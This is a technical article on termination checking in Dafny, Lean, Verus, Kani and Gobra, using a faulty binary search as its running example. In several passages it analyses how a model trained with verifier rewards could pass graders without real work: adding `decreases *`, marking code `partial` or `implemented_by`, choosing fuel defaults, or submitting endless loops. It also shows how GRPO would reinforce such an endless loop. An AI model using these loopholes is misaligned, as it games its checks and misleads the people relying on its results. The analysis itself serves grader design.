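For some programs, no single parameter falls at every call. The standard example, which the Dafny tutorial also uses, is Ackermann's function. For natural numbers m and n, three equations define it:

```
Ack(0, n) = n + 1
Ack(m, 0) = Ack(m − 1, 1)                 if m > 0
Ack(m, n) = Ack(m − 1, Ack(m, n − 1))     if m > 0 and n > 0
```

In Dafny, the function carries the clause `decreases m, n`. The measure is the pair (m, n), which Dafny compares lexicographically. The pair gets smaller if m falls, whatever happens to n, but if m stays the same, n has to fall.

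| Call made from Ack(m, n) | m | n | Is the pair smaller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ack(m − 1, 1), when n = 0 | falls | rises from 0 to 1 | yes |
| Ack(m, n − 1) | stays the same | falls | yes |
| Ack(m − 1, result of the inner call) | falls | may rise | yes |

For instance, Ack(2, 3) first computes Ack(2, 2), which is 7, and then calls Ack(1, 7). The second number, n, rises from 3 to 7, but the first, m, falls from 2 to 1. Such a pair cannot fall forever, because m can fall only finitely many times, and n can fall only finitely many times between those steps.

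The order of the parts matters. The proof would fail with `decreases n, m`, because n rises in some calls. Dafny's guess for this function is `m, n`, so the clause is optional here.

Programmers more often have to write a measure themselves when two methods call each other. In an example from the Dafny reference manual, method A(x) calls B(x), and B(x) calls A(x − 1) unless x is 0. Dafny guesses x as the measure for both, and the proof fails at the call from A to B because x does not change. Writing `decreases x` for A and `decreases x, 0` for B fixes this.

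This works because Dafny adds an imaginary value, ⊤, to the end of every measure, and ⊤ is larger than any value a program can contain. A's measure is then (x, ⊤) and B's is (x, 0, ⊤). When A calls B, x stays the same and the second part falls from ⊤ to 0. When B calls A, x falls.

Dafny also adds two values to the front of each measure, based on which modules depend on one another and which methods call which. These values decrease whenever a method calls another that cannot lead back to it, so such calls never need a `decreases` clause.

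### Opting out with `decreases *`

Some programs have no known proof of termination. The Dafny tutorial gives the example of a loop that halves n if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, until n reaches 1. The claim that this loop always stops is the Collatz conjecture, which is still unproven. Other programs, such as servers, are meant to run forever. For both kinds, Dafny has a termination opt-out, `decreases *`, which makes the verifier skip the termination proof and check everything else. According to the Dafny reference manual, using it is sound only for partial correctness.

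The faulty search is partially correct for every sorted array, and its Dafny version uses the invariants from the proof in the first section. If a programmer replaces `decreases hi - lo` with `decreases *` and adds `decreases *` to the method's specification, the only failing condition disappears. Dafny then accepts the search, even though it loops forever whenever the answer isn't 0.

The manual restricts the opt-out in the following ways:

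- It is available for loops and for methods that the compiler turns into running code. Functions, lemmas and other ghost methods cannot use it, and neither can loops in ghost code.
- The asterisk has to stand alone, so a clause cannot combine it with a measure.
- A method that contains a loop marked `decreases *` must itself carry `decreases *`, and so must every method that calls it, all the way up to the main program.
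- A for loop with no upper bound, written `for i := 0 to *`, counts as marked `decreases *` if it has no decreases clause. The method around it must still carry the mark.

Functions cannot use the opt-out because a definition such as f(x) = f(x) + 1 would make the logic inconsistent. Ghost methods are restricted for a related reason. If a ghost method consisted of an endless loop and had the postcondition 0 = 1, it would be partially correct, as any endless loop is, and a caller could rely on the postcondition. Because the compiler removes ghost code, the running program would skip the loop and execute code that the verifier had approved on the basis of a false claim. If a compiled method had the same body and postcondition, the program would get stuck in the loop and never reach the code that relies on the postcondition.

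Because of the rule about callers, someone designing a task for a language model can rule out the opt-out without banning it by name. Suppose the task fixes the method's heading, including its whole specification, and this does not contain `decreases *`. The model then cannot use the mark on any loop in the method's body. It can write a helper method that carries the mark, but the required method may not call it. The grader can also rule out the opt-out by adding an unmarked main program that calls the method, because Dafny will then reject any solution in which the method is marked.

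This only works if the grader compares the entire specification with the original. In the programming tasks of Breen and colleagues, the model receives a method signature and a formal specification, and the evaluation accepts only solutions that leave the specification unmodified. During generation, their system checks that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still present. It also searches for forbidden shortcuts from a list, such as `assume`, which introduces a claim without proof, and `{:verify false}`, which turns off verification of a method. `decreases *` is not on the list, and adding it to a specification leaves every `requires` and `ensures` clause intact.

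Based on this description, a model could add `decreases *` and still pass the automatic checks. Whether the solution was then accepted would depend on a second language model, which reviews each file for other forms of cheating, and on how strictly the final evaluation enforced the rule against changes. A grader could catch the addition by also searching for `decreases *`, or remove it by restoring the original heading before running the verifier.

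### Two limits that have nothing to do with termination

Dafny's `{:fuel}` attribute controls how many times the verifier may unfold a function's definition, replacing a call with the function's body, while it looks for a proof. Unlike the counter of the same name in Lean, it has no effect on how the program runs.

To prove that the factorial of n equals n · (n − 1) · (n − 2) times the factorial of n − 3, for n of at least 3, the verifier has to unfold the definition three times. The default fuel setting for recursive functions is `1,2`, so the proof may fail unless the user adds intermediate steps or raises the fuel to `3,4`. The Dafny reference manual advises care with higher settings because they can make verification slower. More fuel does not help a function pass the termination check. For f(x) = f(x) + 1, the check requires x < x, which is false however often the verifier may unfold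 the definition.

The verifier can also run out of time, since Z3 may search for a proof for a very long time. Users can limit the search in seconds with `{:timeLimit}`, or in the solver's own resource units with `{:resource_limit}`. In the manual's examples, verifying a method that asserts only `true` uses about 8,000 units. Another method asserts that (1 + a²)·c divided by (1 + a²) equals c. With a limit of 30,000 units, its verification fails after using about 37,000, because Z3 tends to overshoot. This method has no loops or recursion, so it certainly terminates, but its verification is expensive because multiplying and dividing unknown numbers is hard for the solver.

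A verifier reward therefore has its own timeout, and reaching it doesn't show whether the generated program stops. A model can sometimes avoid the timeout by adding assertions that break the proof into smaller steps, which the compiler ignores. If the grader gives 0 for both a failed proof and an exhausted limit, a program that is merely hard to verify gets the same score as the faulty search.

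## How Lean demands termination: recursion, measures and fuel

Like Dafny, Lean accepts an ordinary recursive function only with evidence that it terminates, because a function that never returns could make the logic inconsistent. The requirement is more fundamental in Lean, though. Breitner (2025) explains in *Recursive Definitions in Lean* that Lean's underlying logic has no recursive functions, so Lean has to translate every recursive definition into a form the logic supports.

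The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* describes two steps. Lean first builds a version of the function that still contains the recursion, and the compiler turns this version into the code that runs. Lean then looks for a justification to submit to the kernel, the part of Lean that checks every definition and proof. The choice of justification does not affect the compiled code. A theorem about a Lean program is therefore about the kernel's version, and it applies to the running program only if the two versions agree. They usually do, but some of the keywords below can make them differ.

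### Recursion on the structure of the argument

A natural number in Lean is either 0 or k + 1 for some smaller number k. The following function lists the numbers below n in descending order, so `countdown 3` is the list 2, 1, 0.

```
def countdown (n : Nat) : List Nat :=
  match n with
  | 0 => []
  | k + 1 => k :: countdown k
```

Here `match` distinguishes the two forms of n, `[]` is the empty list, and `::` puts an element in front of a list. The recursive call is on k, which is a part of n. A function is structurally recursive if the same parameter shrinks to a part of itself at every recursive call. Such a function needs no measure or annotation. The same applies to recursion on lists and trees, which also consist of smaller parts.

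For each such type, Lean has an operator that supplies a table of a function's results for all smaller arguments. For example, suppose a function `half` returns 0 for 0 and 1, and half(n) + 1 for n + 2. At n + 2, the first entry in the table is the result for n + 1 and the second is the result for n. Lean replaces the call half(n) with the second entry, so the translated function no longer calls itself. If a call needs a result that the table doesn't contain, the translation fails.

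This check depends on the form of the program, so it misses functions that obviously terminate. Suppose `countdown` tests whether n is 0 and otherwise calls itself on n − 1. Lean doesn't recognize n − 1 as a part of n, so it looks for a measure instead. In The Lean Language Reference's examples, this succeeds if the test is `n = 0` and fails if it is `n == 0`. The first test gives the automatic proof the fact that n is not 0 in a form it can use, while the second gives it only a statement about a computed true-or-false value. Both programs do the same thing, but a verifier reward would accept only the first.

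### The measure for the binary search

The binary search is not structurally recursive, because the midpoint is not a structural subterm of lo or hi. It needs well-founded recursion, in which every recursive call must lower a measure. Here is the repaired search, written as a recursive function. A search of the whole array starts with lo = 0 and hi = n, the array's length.

```
def search (a : Array Int) (key : Int) (lo hi : Nat) : Nat :=
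  if lo < hi then
    let mid := (lo + hi) / 2
    if a[mid]! < key then search a key (mid + 1) hi
    else search a key lo mid
  else lo
termination_by hi - lo
decreasing_by all_goals omega
```

The exclamation mark in `a[mid]!` lets the program read an element without a proof that the position exists. `termination_by` names the measure, and `decreasing_by` says how to prove that it falls. There is one statement to prove for each recursive call:

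```
lo < hi,  a[mid]! < key          ⊢   hi − (mid + 1) < hi − lo
lo < hi,  not (a[mid]! < key)    ⊢   mid − lo < hi − lo
```

The assumptions are to the left of ⊢ and the claim is to the right, and mid is (lo + hi)/2 rounded down. The first claim follows from lo ≤ mid and the second from mid < hi. `omega`, an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic, proves both. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0. The measure therefore can't become negative, and Lean doesn't need the separate lower bound that Dafny checks.

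In the faulty search, the first call is `search a key mid hi`, and the claim becomes hi − mid < hi − lo. Dafny could not prove this condition, and Lean rejects the definition too. Lean lets the user write the proof by hand after `decreasing_by`, but no such proof exists for the faulty search. When the search gets stuck, it calls itself with the same arguments, so every measure has the same value before and after the call.

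Programmers can often leave out both annotations. Lean tries the sizes of the parameters as measures, and also tries e₂ − e₁ if the code around a recursive call guarantees that e₁ < e₂. It then tries combinations of these candidates. For a binary search in The Lean Language Reference, with bounds i and j, it finds the pair (j, j − i), although j − i alone would be enough. If no candidate works, Lean prints a table showing how each one behaved at the recursive calls it checked.

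A Lean function must also terminate on every argument its types allow, including those the program never uses. The last section described a Dafny loop that counts i up to n while i ≠ n, where adding the invariant i ≤ n made the proof succeed. Written as a Lean function of i and n, this loop runs forever when i starts above n. The programmer must either change the test to i < n or add a proof of i ≤ n as an argument.

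In Lean, a value is accessible if every smaller value is accessible. Nothing is smaller than 0, so 0 is accessible, and therefore so are 1, 2 and all other natural numbers. An order is well-founded if all its values are accessible. For the kernel, Lean turns the search into a function that recurses over the proof that its measure is accessible. Each call uses up part of that proof.

The drawback is that the kernel has to work through the termination proof whenever it computes with the function. The Lean Language Reference gives the example of division by repeated subtraction, much like Hoare's program, except that it returns 0 when the divisor is 0. The kernel can't confirm by evaluating the definition alone that dividing n by 0 gives 0, so a user has to prove it from the defining equation, which Lean supplies as a theorem.

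The function that Lean proves terminating can also differ slightly from the one that runs. Before stating what must decrease, Lean rewrites the function's body with rules that add useful assumptions, and users can add their own rules. The rewriting affects only the kernel's version, not the compiled code. The Lean Language Reference warns that a badly chosen rule can remove or hide part of the body, so that Lean accepts a function whose compiled code runs forever.

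### What `partial` hides from proofs

According to *Definitions* in the Lean Language Reference, a recursive function can be opaque to the kernel instead of being proved to terminate. The keyword `partial` makes a function opaque in this way, and Lean then does not try to prove termination. The faulty search compiles when marked `partial`, but it still runs forever on the same inputs.

The kernel still checks that the return type has at least one value and that the body has the right type, assuming that the recursive calls do. It then discards the body and keeps an opaque constant, a name with a type but no definition that proofs can unfold. In the logic, the partial search is just some function that takes an array, a key and two numbers and returns a number. Without the condition on the return type, a user could declare a function that returns a value of the empty type, which would be a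 contradiction.

Lean can therefore accept `partial def f (x : Nat) : Nat := f x + 1`, although the same definition would make Dafny's logic inconsistent. The equation f(x) = f(x) + 1 cannot cause a contradiction if no proof can use it.

The loss is considerable even for functions that terminate. *Why can't we reason about general recursion?* (Bradley, 2025) defines a partial function `silly` that returns n if n is even and otherwise calls itself on n + 1. It never needs more than two calls. A second function has the same body but calls `silly` where `silly` calls itself. The two functions always return the same number, but nobody can prove this in Lean, because the proof would need the equation that defines `silly`.

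Lean can prove only those facts about a partial function that would be true of any function of its type. The Lean Language Reference gives the example of `nextPrime`, which tries one number after another until it finds a prime. It always terminates because there are infinitely many primes, but proving this in Lean would take some work, so the function is declared partial. Lean can prove that two functions that insert `nextPrime n` into the same sentence are equal, but not that `nextPrime n` is prime.

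Lean's `partial` therefore gives up both the termination proof and the correctness proof, whereas Dafny's `decreases *` gives up only the termination proof. If a task fixes the function's name and a specification that some functions of that type would violate, a model gains nothing by marking the function `partial`, because it can no longer prove that the function meets the specification.

Rossel (2021) found that a function can call a partial function without being marked partial itself. Lean compiles the partial function as a hidden unsafe definition and gives callers only the opaque constant. *PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026), a translator from Python to Lean, relies on this when it moves nested helpers into separate partial definitions so that the enclosing function can stay an ordinary one.

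So even a full correctness theorem doesn't always guarantee termination in Lean. Let g be a partial function from numbers to numbers that never returns. Suppose a second function computes the right index r and then returns r + (g(x) − g(x)). This second function provably returns r, because any number minus itself is 0. But the compiled program hangs when it calls g, unless the compiler removes the calls. To rule this out, a grader has to examine every function the program can reach.

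### Other ways around a termination proof

An `unsafe` definition has even fewer restrictions. It can use any recursion, its return type may be empty, and it can treat a value of one type as a value of another. Every definition that refers to it must also be marked `unsafe`, just as every caller of a method marked `decreases *` must repeat that annotation. Theorems cannot refer to an `unsafe` definition.

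The attribute `implemented_by` makes the compiler use one function in place of another, usually for speed, while the kernel keeps the original. In one example from The Lean Language Reference, the replacement compares two trees by first checking whether they are the same object in memory. But Lean has no way to prove that the replacement behaves like the original. Someone could prove the repaired search correct and then attach the faulty one, marked `partial`, as its implementation. The program would then loop even though the theorem was still true.

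The newest of these options is `partial_fixpoint`, which Breitner called "brand-new" in 2025. It requires no termination proof, but unlike `partial`, it lets proofs use the function's defining equation. Lean allows it when a general argument shows that at least one function satisfies that equation. Such an argument exists for functions whose recursive calls are all tail calls and whose return type has at least one value, which is the case Leino described.

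The faulty search qualifies, but its equation is consistent with any answer in the state where the search gets stuck, so nobody can prove the result correct.

The user can prove more if the function returns an option, which is either `some r`, for a result r, or `none`. In Lean's logic, a function defined this way with `partial_fixpoint` equals `none` on every input for which it would run forever, although the compiled program keeps running on those inputs and never returns `none`. Lean also generates a partial correctness theorem, which lets the user prove a claim about every result r by assuming it for the results of the recursive calls and proving it for the body. The invariant from the first section is enough to prove that whenever the faulty search equals `some r`, r is the right index. Dafny gives the same guarantee under `decreases *`.

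| Kind of definition | Termination proof | What proofs can use | Must callers carry the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Required | The defining equation | No mark |
| `partial` | None | Only the type | No |
| `unsafe` | None | Nothing | Yes |
| `partial_fixpoint` | None | The defining equation, plus partial correctness for options | No |

### Giving the search fuel

Programmers can also make any function terminate by giving it fuel, an extra number that drops by one at each recursive call. When the fuel reaches zero and there is still work to do, the function returns `none`. Here is the repaired search with fuel:

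```
def searchF (a : Array Int) (key : Int)
    (fuel lo hi : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if lo < hi then
    match fuel with
    | 0 => none
    | k + 1 =>
      let mid := (lo + hi) / 2
      if a[mid]! < key then searchF a key k (mid + 1) hi
      else searchF a key k lo mid
  else some lo
```

Lean accepts this as structural recursion on the fuel. It accepts the faulty version just as readily, since only the fuel has to shrink. For the earlier array 3, 7, 7, 12, 20 and the key 10, with five units of fuel, the two versions behave as follows:

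| Fuel left | Repaired: lo, hi | Faulty: lo, hi |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| 4 | 3, 5 | 2, 5 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| 2 | 3, 3: returns `some 3` | 2, 3 |
| 1 | | 2, 3 |
| 0 | | 2, 3: returns `none` |

When the right answer is not 0, the faulty search returns `none` however much fuel it gets, because `lo` never reaches `hi`. One can prove this in Lean for every amount of fuel, which shows that the original loop never ends in those cases. Running the loop with a finite time limit could not show this.

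Now consider the theorem that one would naturally prove first:

```
a is sorted  and  searchF a key n 0 n = some r   ⟹   r is the right index
```

The theorem holds for both versions, by the same invariant as before. It would also hold for a function that returned `none` on every input. It does not guarantee that the search ever produces a result, so it proves only partial correctness, even though the function always terminates.

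The missing claim is that the fuel never runs out:

```
hi − lo ≤ fuel   ⟹   searchF a key fuel lo hi ≠ none
```

The proof is by induction on the fuel. If lo < hi is false, the function returns `some lo` at once. Otherwise hi − lo is at least 1, so there is at least one unit of fuel and the recursive call runs with one unit less. This gap also shrinks by at least 1, so the remaining fuel still covers it. The gap starts at n, so n units are enough for any array of length n. The claim is false for the faulty search. With the array `[3]` and the key 10, it uses its only unit without moving lo and returns `none`.

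The key step is to prove that the gap shrinks at every call, which Lean also required under `termination_by`. Fuel only postpones this proof, and Lean accepts the function even if nobody supplies it. A specification can make the proof necessary by requiring that, for every sorted array and every key, the function returns `some r`, where `r` is the correct index. The repaired search satisfies this specification, but the faulty one doesn't.

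It is also easy to give a correct program slightly too little fuel. Suppose the function checks the fuel before it checks whether lo < hi. The last call, which only returns the answer, then also needs a unit, so the guarantee requires n + 1 units. With n units, the search returns `none` on empty and one-element arrays, and on two-element arrays whose second element is at least the key. It works on all longer arrays, so ordinary tests could easily miss the mistake, and the theorem about `some r` would not rule it out.

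### A default value in place of `none`

Some programmers avoid options and return an ordinary number when the fuel runs out. The caller then can't tell an exhausted search from a finished one. For the faulty search in the example above, where the right answer is 3, the outcome depends on the default:

| Value returned at zero fuel | Result | What the caller would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| `none` | `none` | The search ran out of fuel |
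| 0 | 0 | All five elements are at least 10 |
| n | 5 | All five elements are below 10 |
| lo | 2 | The element 7 at index 2 is at least 10 |
| hi | 3 | The element 12 at index 3 is the first that is at least 10 |

With 0, n or lo as the default, the full specification is false, so trying to prove it would expose the fault. A weaker specification might not expose it. For example, a specification that only requires every element before the result to be below the key holds with 0 or lo as the default. A grader that runs tests would record a wrong answer instead of a timeout.

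With hi as the default, the faulty search always returns the right answer if it has n units of fuel. If the answer is 0, the search finishes by itself. Otherwise, the gap between lo and hi shrinks to 1 within n − 1 passes, and hi is then the right answer. Lean would accept a proof of total correctness, and the proof would be sound. But the default hides an endless loop, and the search would use up all its fuel whenever the answer isn't 0. For an array of a million elements, that means a million passes, while the repaired search needs at most 20.

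### Loops inside Lean

The examples so far are recursive functions, but Lean also has a `while` loop. Until recently, its implementation was a partial definition. Bentkamp (2025), in *Verifying while loops (with mvcgen)*, pointed out that this made it impossible to prove anything about such loops. The replies mentioned plans for a `while ... decreasing` syntax that includes the termination proof, and for a way to postpone that proof until someone wants to prove something about the loop.

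The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026) reports a solution, released in June 2026, that is closer to the second plan. Existing `while` loops now use a new definition, with no change to their source code. The definition comes with an equation that proofs can use to unfold a loop one pass at a time. Lean's tool for verifying such programs, `mvcgen`, can handle a loop if the user supplies an invariant and a measure in the natural numbers. The faulty search with a `while` loop still compiles without a measure, which is needed only when someone tries to verify the search this way.

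Gloeckle and colleagues use Velvet, a language for imperative programs inside Lean. A Velvet loop can carry a `decreasing` clause next to its invariants, which for the repaired search would be `decreasing hi - lo`. Much like Dafny, Velvet turns the annotations into statements to prove. It passes them to an automatic solver, CVC5, and whatever the solver can't prove remains as an ordinary Lean goal, which a language model can try to prove step by step. If that proof fails, it shows what is missing more precisely than a failed solver run does.

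WybeCoder comes in two forms. In the simpler one, a model writes the program and its proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. In the other, one agent writes the program while others try to prove the individual statements in parallel. The program changes only if one of them reports that its statement seems unprovable. For the faulty search, that statement would be hi − mid < hi − lo, and the report would point directly to the assignment that needs the "+ 1". Each invariant has a name that carries over to the statements derived from it, so proofs that still work can be kept when the program changes.

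Gloeckle and colleagues tested WybeCoder on Velvet versions of two sets of verification tasks, Verina and Clever. The best results came from the simpler form with Claude 4.5 Opus, which solved 74.1% of the Verina tasks and 62.1% of the Clever tasks, with 16 attempts per task and up to 32 rounds of revision per attempt. The Verina figure includes tasks whose specification a model proved impossible to satisfy, and most models found 12 of these. The agents working in parallel verified heapsort, a fairly demanding sorting algorithm, after the researchers divided it into three routines with separate specifications. This took 357 agents in total.

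These rates would have been higher without a second model that judges whether a solution is imperative. Many early solutions just called a library function that solved the task. With parallel agents, GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the Verina tasks without the judge and 51.9% with it. The judge also matters for termination, because a program that only calls a library function has no loop of its own and needs no measure.

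The original version of Clever, which is for functional Lean programs, has a clause in its specifications that could pass for a termination guarantee. It says that there exists a result equal to the implementation's output:

```
∃ result,  implementation x = result  ∧  result meets the conditions
```

To prove the first half, one chooses `implementation x` as the result. This leaves `implementation x = implementation x`, which is true by reflexivity, the rule that everything equals itself. The same proof works for every function in Lean's logic, including a partial one that never returns, so the first half adds no evidence of termination. For an ordinary definition, Lean's own termination check provides that evidence. For a search with fuel, the first half holds even when the output is `none`, and only the conditions on the result can exclude that case.

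## Proving correctness only for runs that finish

Some programs cannot be proved to terminate because they are meant to run forever. A web server, for example, waits for a request, answers it and waits for the next one. The Dafny tutorial mentions programs that process an endless stream of input. A verifier can handle such programs if it drops the termination requirement and proves only partial correctness, which means that if a run finishes, its result meets the specification.

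Interpreters, which are programs that run other programs, are a similar case. If the program being run loops forever, a faithful interpreter must loop forever too. Proving the interpreter totally correct would therefore require assuming that the program halts, and no procedure can check this assumption in every case. A proof of partial correctness doesn't need the assumption, because it only shows that whenever the interpreter returns a value, the program it ran produces that value.

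A server's main loop never returns, so under partial correctness a postcondition on its result guarantees nothing. The verifier still proves that every pass through the loop preserves the invariant, for instance that no account balance is negative, and that the code never reads outside an array. The routine that answers a single request should finish and can have an ordinary termination proof, so only the main loop needs an exemption from termination checking.

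### A loop with no known termination proof

The Collatz loop halves even numbers and turns an odd n into 3n + 1 until it reaches 1. It seems to stop from every positive starting number, but nobody has proved that it does. Starting from 6, it passes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2, and stops at 1 after 8 steps. Starting from 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. The number itself can't be the termination measure because it often rises, and nobody has found another measure that works.

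Here is a Dafny version that counts the steps:

```
function T(m: nat): nat
{ if m % 2 == 0 then m / 2 else 3 * m + 1 }

function Iter(k: nat, n: nat): nat
{ if k == 0 then n else T(Iter(k - 1, n)) }

method Steps(n: nat) returns (k: nat)
  ensures Iter(k, n) == 1
  decreases *
{
  var m := n;
  k := 0;
  while m != 1
    invariant m == Iter(k, n)
    decreases *
  { m := T(m); k := k + 1; }
}
```

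`Iter(k, n)` is the number that the loop reaches from n after k steps, and the postcondition requires `Iter(k, n)` to be 1 for the returned k. The invariant holds at the start, when k is 0 and m is n. Each pass applies `T` to m and adds 1 to k, which preserves the invariant. When the loop ends, m is 1, so `Iter(k, n)` is also 1.

Every count this method returns is therefore right. If a starting number never leads to 1, the method runs forever instead of returning a wrong count. One such number is 0, since half of 0 is 0, and nobody knows whether there are others. Each finished run also proves that its starting number leads to 1. For example, the method returns 111 for 27, and anyone can check this by applying `T` 111 times.

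Fuel would be a poor substitute here, because nobody knows a formula that always gives enough.

Partial correctness is also a useful intermediate result when a termination proof is possible. *Partial Incorrectness Logic* (2025) derives total correctness from two separate proofs, one of partial correctness and one of termination from every starting state that the precondition allows. It recommends this split because partial correctness is conceptually easier to prove and specialised methods exist for proving termination. For the repaired binary search, the termination proof adds only the measure hi − lo to the invariants from the partial correctness proof. But Apt and Olderog report that Hoare's 1971 termination proof for his program FIND needed invariants that the partial correctness proof had not required.

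### What an endless loop can prove

The faulty binary search fails no check except termination, so a verifier that omits this check accepts it. The verifier also accepts a program that does nothing at all, and Hoare's rule for loops explains why. Take `true` as both the invariant and the loop condition, and take as the body `skip`, the command that does nothing:

```
         {true ∧ true} skip {true}
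------------------------------------------
{true} while true do skip {true ∧ ¬true}
```

The upper line holds because `skip` changes nothing. The lower line then follows, and its postcondition is a contradiction. A contradiction implies every condition, so the loop is partially correct for any postcondition.

The Viper Project's tutorial shows the same effect in Gobra. A function called `infiniteZero` contains an endless loop followed by `return 0`, and its postcondition is `false`. The main program calls this function and asserts that the result is 1. Gobra accepts both the function and the assertion.

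All of these programs should pass under partial correctness, which only rules out wrong results. Neither the faulty search nor an endless loop ever returns a wrong result. The assertion that `infiniteZero` returns 1 can't cause one either, because the program never gets past the call.

But a reward should favour programs that people can use, and this one can't separate them from useless ones. Suppose the specification of the binary search includes `decreases *`, and a model can submit either version of the search or an endless loop. On the ten tests from the second section, two of which have the answer 0, the results are:

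| Program | Partial correctness | Total correctness | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired search | Accepted | Accepted | 10 |
| Faulty search | Accepted | Rejected | 2 |
| Endless loop | Accepted | Rejected | 0 |

The endless loop is also the easiest of the three to write. It needs no invariants, and the same few lines work for every task that allows the opt-out. Suppose a model being trained with GRPO makes four attempts at a hard task. One is an endless loop, which earns 1, and the other three are genuine attempts that earn 0 because their proofs fail. Before scaling, the endless loop's advantage is 3/4 and each genuine attempt's is −1/4, so training makes the endless loop more likely. Once the model writes it every time, every advantage is 0 and the reward no longer changes what the model writes.

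People who prove partial correctness for their own programs run a smaller risk because they know they have not yet proved termination, and they would notice a loop that does nothing.

### How verifiers treat loops without a measure

Verifiers differ in whether they require a termination measure by default and in how easy exemptions are to spot. Dafny requires one, and every method that calls an exempt method must also be marked `decreases *`. Gobra checks termination only if the programmer requests it.

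Kani, a verifier for the programming language Rust, also leaves termination to the programmer. It normally checks every pass a loop can make. According to *Kani* (2026), a loop that computes the greatest common divisor of two 64-bit numbers has a maximum number of passes, but checking them all would take too much computation. The programmer can instead supply an invariant and a list of the variables the loop may change, and Kani then uses Hoare's rule to prove partial correctness. Proving total correctness also requires a `loop_decreases` clause with a measure.

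Verus, another verifier for Rust, allowed executable code to run forever as of *Verus* (2023). According to its current documentation, *Lightweight termination checking*, Verus still allows this in principle, but by default it requires a `decreases` clause on every loop and recursive function in executable code. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), which describes training data for models that write Verus proofs, lists a ban on infinite loops among its anti-cheating policies.

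A programmer can switch the check off for a function, a module or a whole crate (Rust's term for a package) with the attribute `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause`. The check is a lint, an aid for catching mistakes, rather than a complete guarantee. It shows that a function terminates, assuming that all the functions it calls do.

This makes an exemption easier to hide than in Dafny. Someone could put the faulty binary search in a helper function that has the attribute, and the function that calls the helper would still pass the check without having the attribute itself. A grader for Verus therefore has to search all the submitted code for the attribute, while a grader for Dafny only has to check the required method for `decreases *`.

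Gobra's `decreases _` annotation is even riskier than Dafny's `decreases *`, which only leaves termination unproved. It makes Gobra assume, without checking, that a function terminates, so a misplaced `decreases _` gives a false guarantee of termination. The Viper Project's tutorial gives the example of a Fibonacci function that, because of a typo, calls itself on n − 0 instead of n − 1. Gobra accepts this function with `decreases _`, and then also accepts a termination proof for a second function that calls the first and then does something important. In practice, the second function never gets past the call. According to the tutorial, the annotation is justified if another tool has proved termination, or while a team is adding proofs to an existing program step by step.

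### Isolating `partial` in a helper

In Lean, giving up the termination proof is more limiting, because proofs can't use the body of a partial function. Gupta and colleagues reduce this problem in PastaLean, their translator from Python to Lean. Python programmers often define a helper inside another function, for instance to search a grid, and Lean may not be able to prove automatically that the helper terminates.

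Gupta and colleagues considered three ways to keep such a helper nested in Lean, and none worked. A plain `let` definition can't call itself, and Lean requires a termination proof for a `let rec` definition, which can. A helper in a `where` clause can be partial, but this makes the surrounding function partial too. PastaLean therefore moves the helper out of the function, marks only the helper as `partial`, and passes it the variables it needs as extra arguments.

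Proofs can then use the surrounding function's definition but not the helper's. For example, if a function returns the number of rows in a grid and the number of paths computed by the helper, one could prove that the row count is correct but not the path count.

In an example from Gupta and colleagues, a function called `count_paths` calls a helper that can run forever. The helper starts at row 0 and column 0. It returns 1 if it is in the last row, and otherwise adds together its own results for the next row and the next column. It never checks whether it has passed the last column, so on a grid with two or more rows it goes down to the row just above the last one and then moves right along that row forever. The example may be a shortened version of a real program, but Lean would accept `count_paths` as written, as an ordinary function with no sign that it may never return.

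When a function calls itself directly, PastaLean may have to mark the whole function as `partial`, as it does in its translation of quicksort. Quicksort always terminates because each recursive call gets a list at least one element shorter, so the length of the list would serve as a termination measure. But the translation doesn't supply this measure, and nobody can prove in Lean that the function sorts while it is marked `partial`.

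Programmers can add a `Decreases` line to the Python source to give a measure for a loop, and PastaLean turns that measure into a proof obligation. Gupta and colleagues note that proving it rules out a loop that preserves its invariant but never finishes.

The translation can also make a terminating program run forever. A Python generator can produce an endless sequence from which the program takes only the first few items. PastaLean's version computes the entire sequence before the program uses any of it, so the program never receives the first item.

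### When ghost code never returns

The case for partial correctness relies on a program getting stuck when it calls a routine that never finishes, but a call in ghost code doesn't stop the program. Furniss (2022), in *Proving False in Object-Oriented Verification Programs by Exploiting Non-Termination*, used this exception to make three verifiers accept false claims.

Take a routine that does nothing except call itself, with the postcondition 0 = 1. It never returns, so it is partially correct. Now suppose that a program calls it in a ghost statement and then returns 1:

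| Statement | What the verifier concludes | What the running program does |
|---|---|---|
| Ghost call to the endless routine | 0 = 1 holds from here on | Nothing, because the compiler removed the call |
| `return 1` | The result is 0, since anything follows from 0 = 1 | Returns 1 |

Furniss wrote such a program for Gobra, which accepted the postcondition that the result is 0. This is worse than accepting the faulty binary search, because the program finishes and returns a wrong result, which partial correctness should rule out. With the same trick, a binary search could return 0 for every array and still pass verification. It would never time out, but a test where the correct answer isn't 0 would expose it.

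Furniss concludes that ghost code is unsound in a verifier that does not check termination, and suggests that the problem may be common to all verifiers for object-oriented languages. Three examples can't establish the broader claim, and the unsoundness has a different cause in each. Only Gobra left out the termination check by design. KeY, a verifier for Java, checked for methods that depend on themselves but missed two methods that called each other. Dafny requires termination by default, but its check missed a recursion through a function stored in an object. The Dafny example is therefore evidence of a gap in a termination check, not of a flaw in partial correctness.

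The standard rule is that ghost code must always terminate, even where executable code need not. *The spirit of ghost code* derives this rule from the principle that erasing ghost code must make no observable difference to the program's outcome. Ghost code must therefore not change ordinary data or run forever. The article presents a small programming language whose type system enforces both conditions, and proves that erasing ghost code from its programs is safe. F*'s *Ghost Computations* gives the same rule for Pulse, a verification language built on the proof assistant F*, where recursive ghost functions must terminate on all inputs because they would otherwise be unsound.

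The rule also has to cover whatever the ghost code calls. *Verus* handles this by dividing code into three modes:

| Mode | Does the compiler keep the code? | Must it terminate? | May it call executable functions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | No | Yes | No |
| Proof | No | Yes | No |
| Executable | Yes | No | Yes |

An executable function that never returns can still have a false postcondition, but only executable code can call it, so the running program never gets past the call. The Collatz method above is similarly safe because its specification uses only `T` and `Iter`, which both terminate, and the exemption applies only to a loop that actually runs.

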